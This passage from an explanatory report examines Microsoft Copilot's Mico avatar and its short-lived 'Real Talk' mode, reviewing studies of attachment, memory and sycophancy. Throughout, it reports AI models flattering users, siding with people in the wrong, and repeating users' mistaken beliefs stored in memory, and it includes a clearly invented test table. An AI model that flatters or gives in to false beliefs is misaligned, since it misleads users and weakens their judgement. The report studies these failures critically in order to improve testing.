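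*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 participants that made the same comparison. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. All three accounts probably describe one trial, so they should count as one finding. The trial is still useful evidence that a companion with a face need not be addictive, but it tested the whole app, so it cannot show what the avatar contributed.

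### Evidence on remembered details

Memory has had little effect on closeness in experiments. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 992 people who each had five daily conversations with a chatbot about relationships. For one group the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, for another it used a survey the person had filled in, and for the third it had no personal information. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, and average closeness was almost the same with memory (4.18) as without any personal information (4.16).

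Memory may have made people more open. Participants whose chatbot remembered them made an average of 3.34 personal disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Their disclosures also increased faster over the week. This matters for a product that may use stored details to help choose advertisements, even if users don't become attached to it.

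Kirk and colleagues also gave some of their participants a chatbot with memory. People noticed the memory easily, but it affected neither their wellbeing nor how much they liked the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem 3 points more like a friend, and AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. This is some support for including memory in Suleyman's list, since a chatbot can recall a user's words without claiming to have feelings. But memory had a much smaller effect than a warm manner, and people still found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones.

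Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect moderate effects over five days. Copilot can remember someone for months or years, and neither experiment lasted long enough to measure how that affects people.

### A cartoon with an off switch

In the experiments on warmth, voice and memory, researchers chose which version each person used, whereas Copilot users could turn Mico off. That option offers real protection, but probably less to the users who need it most. Those who find the face irritating will turn it off, while those drawn to it, who may be more likely to become attached, will keep it. Turning Mico off also left Copilot's voice and manner unchanged, and these may matter more than the face, since Kirk and colleagues produced attachment without one.

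The large trials recruited adults, so they offer little guidance on children, and Microsoft set no separate age limit for Mico. The trials also leave it unclear whether Mico is safer as a tutor. In the British trial, reliance on the chatbot was nearly 9 points higher among people who discussed emotional subjects than among those who discussed politics, which suggests that an expressive character is better suited to lessons. But Fang and colleagues found that heavy users became more dependent when they talked about impersonal subjects than when they chose their own subjects.

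Microsoft could have studied some of this directly, for example by leaving Mico off by default for a random group of users, then asking them and other users a few months later how lonely they were and how they would feel about losing Copilot. Microsoft said it was developing measures of group conversation but gave no results from them at launch. When it later explained why it was retiring Group Chat and moving Mico, it gave no figures on their social effects.

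## Whether a separate mode can reduce flattery

Real Talk, the part of the Fall Release that Microsoft designed to disagree with people, lasted a little over four months. Microsoft opened it to signed-in American adults in October 2025, extended it worldwide in January 2026 and had closed it by early March.

Microsoft's launch announcement described Real Talk in one sentence, as a style that "challenges assumptions with care" and also adapts to the user. These two aims can easily conflict. VentureBeat (2025) called the style "calibrated pushback" and presented it as a remedy for the flattery people had complained about in ChatGPT.

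### What users saw

Most of the public detail comes from Windows Latest, a news site whose reporter tried Real Talk during the worldwide rollout. The table separates what Microsoft told the site from what the reporter saw or guessed.

| Feature | Microsoft's account | The reporter's account |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Real Talk could challenge a user's ideas | It offered alternative views |
| Visible reasoning | Users could look at Copilot's thinking at any time | The reasoning included guesses about what kind of person the user was |
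| Depth and writing style | No explanation of what the settings meant | Copilot chose both at the start of a chat; "depth" meant emotional depth (a guess) |
| Memory | Copilot's understanding developed as it talked with the user | Copilot began by drawing on past chats and stored details |

When the reporter opened a chat with just a wave, Copilot selected "compressed" depth and a casual style. Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI*, which relied on the same coverage, reports that users adjust these settings themselves. The first-hand account is probably right, but the guess that "depth" means emotional depth is less certain, since "compressed" could just as well refer to the length of an answer.

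One exchange shows how hard it is to recognise real disagreement. The reporter asked for an opinion on AI in Windows, and Copilot criticised Microsoft. Windows Latest said it did so because it had information that the reporter liked to experiment with Windows builds. Someone who writes about Windows for a living may have wanted that answer, even though criticising its own maker made Copilot seem independent.

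Real Talk was also hard to reconcile with Suleyman's rule against giving an assistant the appearance of an inner life. When Windows Latest asked Copilot to describe the mode, it replied that it would "share what actually interests me about a topic". Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own design, but Suleyman had objected to this kind of talk regardless of what produced it. The site also reported that Microsoft said Real Talk was meant to make dialogue more human-like and improve engagement, although Suleyman had written in October that the company was not chasing engagement.

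### Why Microsoft ended it

Microsoft stopped offering Real Talk as a separate feature and told Windows Latest it would "integrate learnings from the early testing into Copilot more broadly." It archived existing Real Talk conversations, and users could not start new ones. Microsoft said Real Talk "was always an experiment," but the October announcement had listed it with the other features without calling it an experiment.

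Users had heard a different reason. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 4 March, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) quoted a Discord community member who had written three days earlier that the mode was "paused to focus on other priorities". Both explanations could be true, but a pause suggests that the feature might return. Two weeks after the post, Suleyman handed Copilot over to Andreou.

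The forum post made a good case for bringing the mode back. Its author wrote that Real Talk admitted gaps in its knowledge and suggested where to check, exposed flaws in an argument, and questioned its own assumptions, all without ordinary Copilot's patronising tone. The Windows Latest reporter also wanted Real Talk back, but partly because it felt familiar and more like a human. These are different qualities, since an assistant could admit gaps in its knowledge without seeming any more human. Both writers were enthusiasts, so their views cannot show what most users thought.

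In its statement, Microsoft did not identify any of the lessons or name a change to Copilot that resulted from them. When it later moved Mico out of voice conversations, it used similar wording, writing that what it had learned was "shaping Copilot going forward". Since Microsoft had promised in October that ordinary Copilot would push back too, a user who finds that Copilot disagrees more today can't tell whether Real Talk contributed.

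### An optional mode or a better default

An optional mode lets people decide when they want an argument, which they might before putting their savings into a café but probably wouldn't while writing a eulogy. People who choose to be challenged are also less likely to resent it. A named mode is also easy to examine, because a reviewer can ask it and the ordinary assistant the same question and compare the answers.

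A separate mode can reduce flattery only for people who choose to use it. A man who is certain that his sister caused their quarrel has no reason to look for a setting that might favor her side, and he may not notice that the ordinary assistant is flattering him. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who think they are already getting a candid opinion have little reason to turn on a mode designed to give them one.

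Building the disagreement into Copilot's default mode would reach him, but it would be a greater commercial risk for Microsoft. Participants in the same experiments rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model that gave them. A company that makes its main product franker therefore risks losing users to a rival that does not. The company can also drop the change without anyone noticing, whereas people noticed within days when Real Talk disappeared.

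A challenging mode makes sense as an addition to an honest default but is a poor substitute for one, because the users who are most sure of themselves would keep using the assistant they had before. On this view, Microsoft was right to want the lessons from Real Talk applied across Copilot, but it should have published some measure of whether they were.

### How much models flatter, and what it does to people

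Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post selected, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

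The researchers then tested the effect of flattery on 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were than those with the disapproving model, and half a point less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Half of those written after flattery contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters after disapproval.

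These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more contrite. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. For them, disapproval would have been bad advice.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the content of replies the same but made the tone either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A mode that made Copilot more casual or blunt without changing its verdicts would therefore probably not reduce the harm. The settings users could see in Real Talk were depth and writing style, and neither shows whether Copilot's verdicts changed.

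### The trade-off between warmth and accuracy

Even if tone alone does little to the reader, training a model to sound warm can change the facts it gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results, then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

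The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Warmth is therefore riskiest for someone like a distressed user with a mistaken idea about a medicine, who is also likely to want it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, to check that the damage did not come from retraining in general. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects.

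This finding complicates Suleyman's belief that developers can choose a personality trait by trait, because training the models to be warmer also made them agree more. But the researchers trained only for warmth. They suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Nobody knows yet how well that would work. The five models were also old by the end of 2026, and companies use more elaborate training than the researchers did, so the effect may be a different size in Copilot.

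### Memory can undo the disagreement

Real Talk leaned on what Copilot remembered about the user. That looks risky, because in several studies memory has made models more agreeable.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, then asked models about ten everyday conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly. Giving a model a short profile distilled from a student's chats made it more likely to find the person not at fault. The increase was 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Giving these models the full conversations had much smaller effects (12, 2 and 4 points), so the profile, or the instruction to personalise that came with it, seems to cause most of the increase. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either,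 which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

However, a later model from the same company, GPT-5.2, did badly on a harder test. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user argues for a mistaken view, fed them to three commercial memory systems and later asked the model a related question. They measured how often the model repeated the user's mistake on questions it otherwise got right. On moral questions, it did this 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time with the memory system Mem0. On science and medicine, the rate stayed below 4%.

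This happens mostly because the systems tend to save the user's claim and discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

This could be a serious weakness for a mode like Real Talk. Suppose Copilot tells a user that he was wrong to read his daughter's messages, and he is not persuaded. If its memory stores only that he believes parents should read their children's messages, later conversations will include his opinion as background but not Copilot's objection. Bensal and colleagues did not test Copilot, which may store memories differently. They found a promising remedy in replacing the saved snippets with a summary of both sides of the conversation, which cut Mem0's rate on moral questions from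 41% to 12.8% with no loss in recalling facts.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate on questions where a stored belief might bias the answer was 97%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. These figures do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases likely to cause failure and counted a model as failing if any of three answers was bad.

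They also tested a remedy, which was to filter out all but the most closely related memories. Sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the filter also mostly stopped the models from remembering what they needed. On questions where a good answer depends on a memory, such as a user's stated preference, failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly tests whether a model correctly ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory.

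None of these researchers tested Copilot. Results for OpenAI's models are probably the closest guide, because Microsoft has relied heavily on them, but Microsoft's own instructions and memory system could make Copilot more or less prone to flattery. Developers have also released newer models since then.

### How to test such a mode: an invented example

A test of Real Talk would need the same two-sided design, since an assistant can avoid flattery just by disagreeing with users. The numbers below are invented.

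Suppose a tester writes 200 messages in which a user states an opinion, always with the same confidence. The user is wrong in 100 and right in the other 100. Some messages concern checkable facts, such as whether antibiotics cure a cold. Others describe personal conflicts that nearly everyone would judge the same way, including some where the user behaved well. The tester sends all 200 to four assistants and counts two kinds of error: agreeing when the user is wrong and disagreeing when the user is right.

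| Invented assistant | Gives in to users who are wrong | Contradicts users who are right | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 45 |
| Careful mode | 15 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 23 |
| Gruff mode | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 45 |
| Assistant that always disagrees | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 |

A tester who looked only at users who are wrong would give the top score to an assistant that always disagrees, and would see no difference between the careful and gruff modes. The difference appears when the tester also counts errors with users who are right. The careful mode is better than the ordinary assistant at telling good opinions from bad ones. The gruff mode is no better at this but disagrees more readily, so it wrongly agrees 25 fewer times and wrongly disagrees 25 more times.

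How much that swap matters depends on how often users are right. If they are right in 80 conversations out of 100, the ordinary assistant makes 12 errors, 8 from giving in to users who are wrong and 4 from contradicting users who are right. The careful mode makes about 9 errors and the gruff mode makes 27, so users would have good reason to switch the gruff mode off.

With 100 messages of each kind, a fall from 40 to 15 is too large to attribute to chance, but a rise from 5 to 8 is not. The tester would need many more messages from people who are right to find out whether the careful mode contradicts them more often.

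The tester should then repeat the whole test with memory switched on, after chats in which the user argued for the same opinion and the assistant objected. Bensal and colleagues found that memory pulled models towards the user's opinion whether the user was right or wrong. When a model had first answered a moral question wrongly, a user's correct opinion stored in memory led it to the right answer at least 72% of the time. A memory system can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on whether the users in the test are right or wrong.

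Microsoft would have had to assign users to Real Talk at random to learn whether it helped them, not just whether it gave good answers. People who choose to be challenged may already be more willing to change their minds, so comparing them with everyone else could overstate the mode's benefits. Microsoft could have run such a trial while Real Talk existed. Outsiders can still test ordinary Copilot, but they can no longer compare it with Real Talk.
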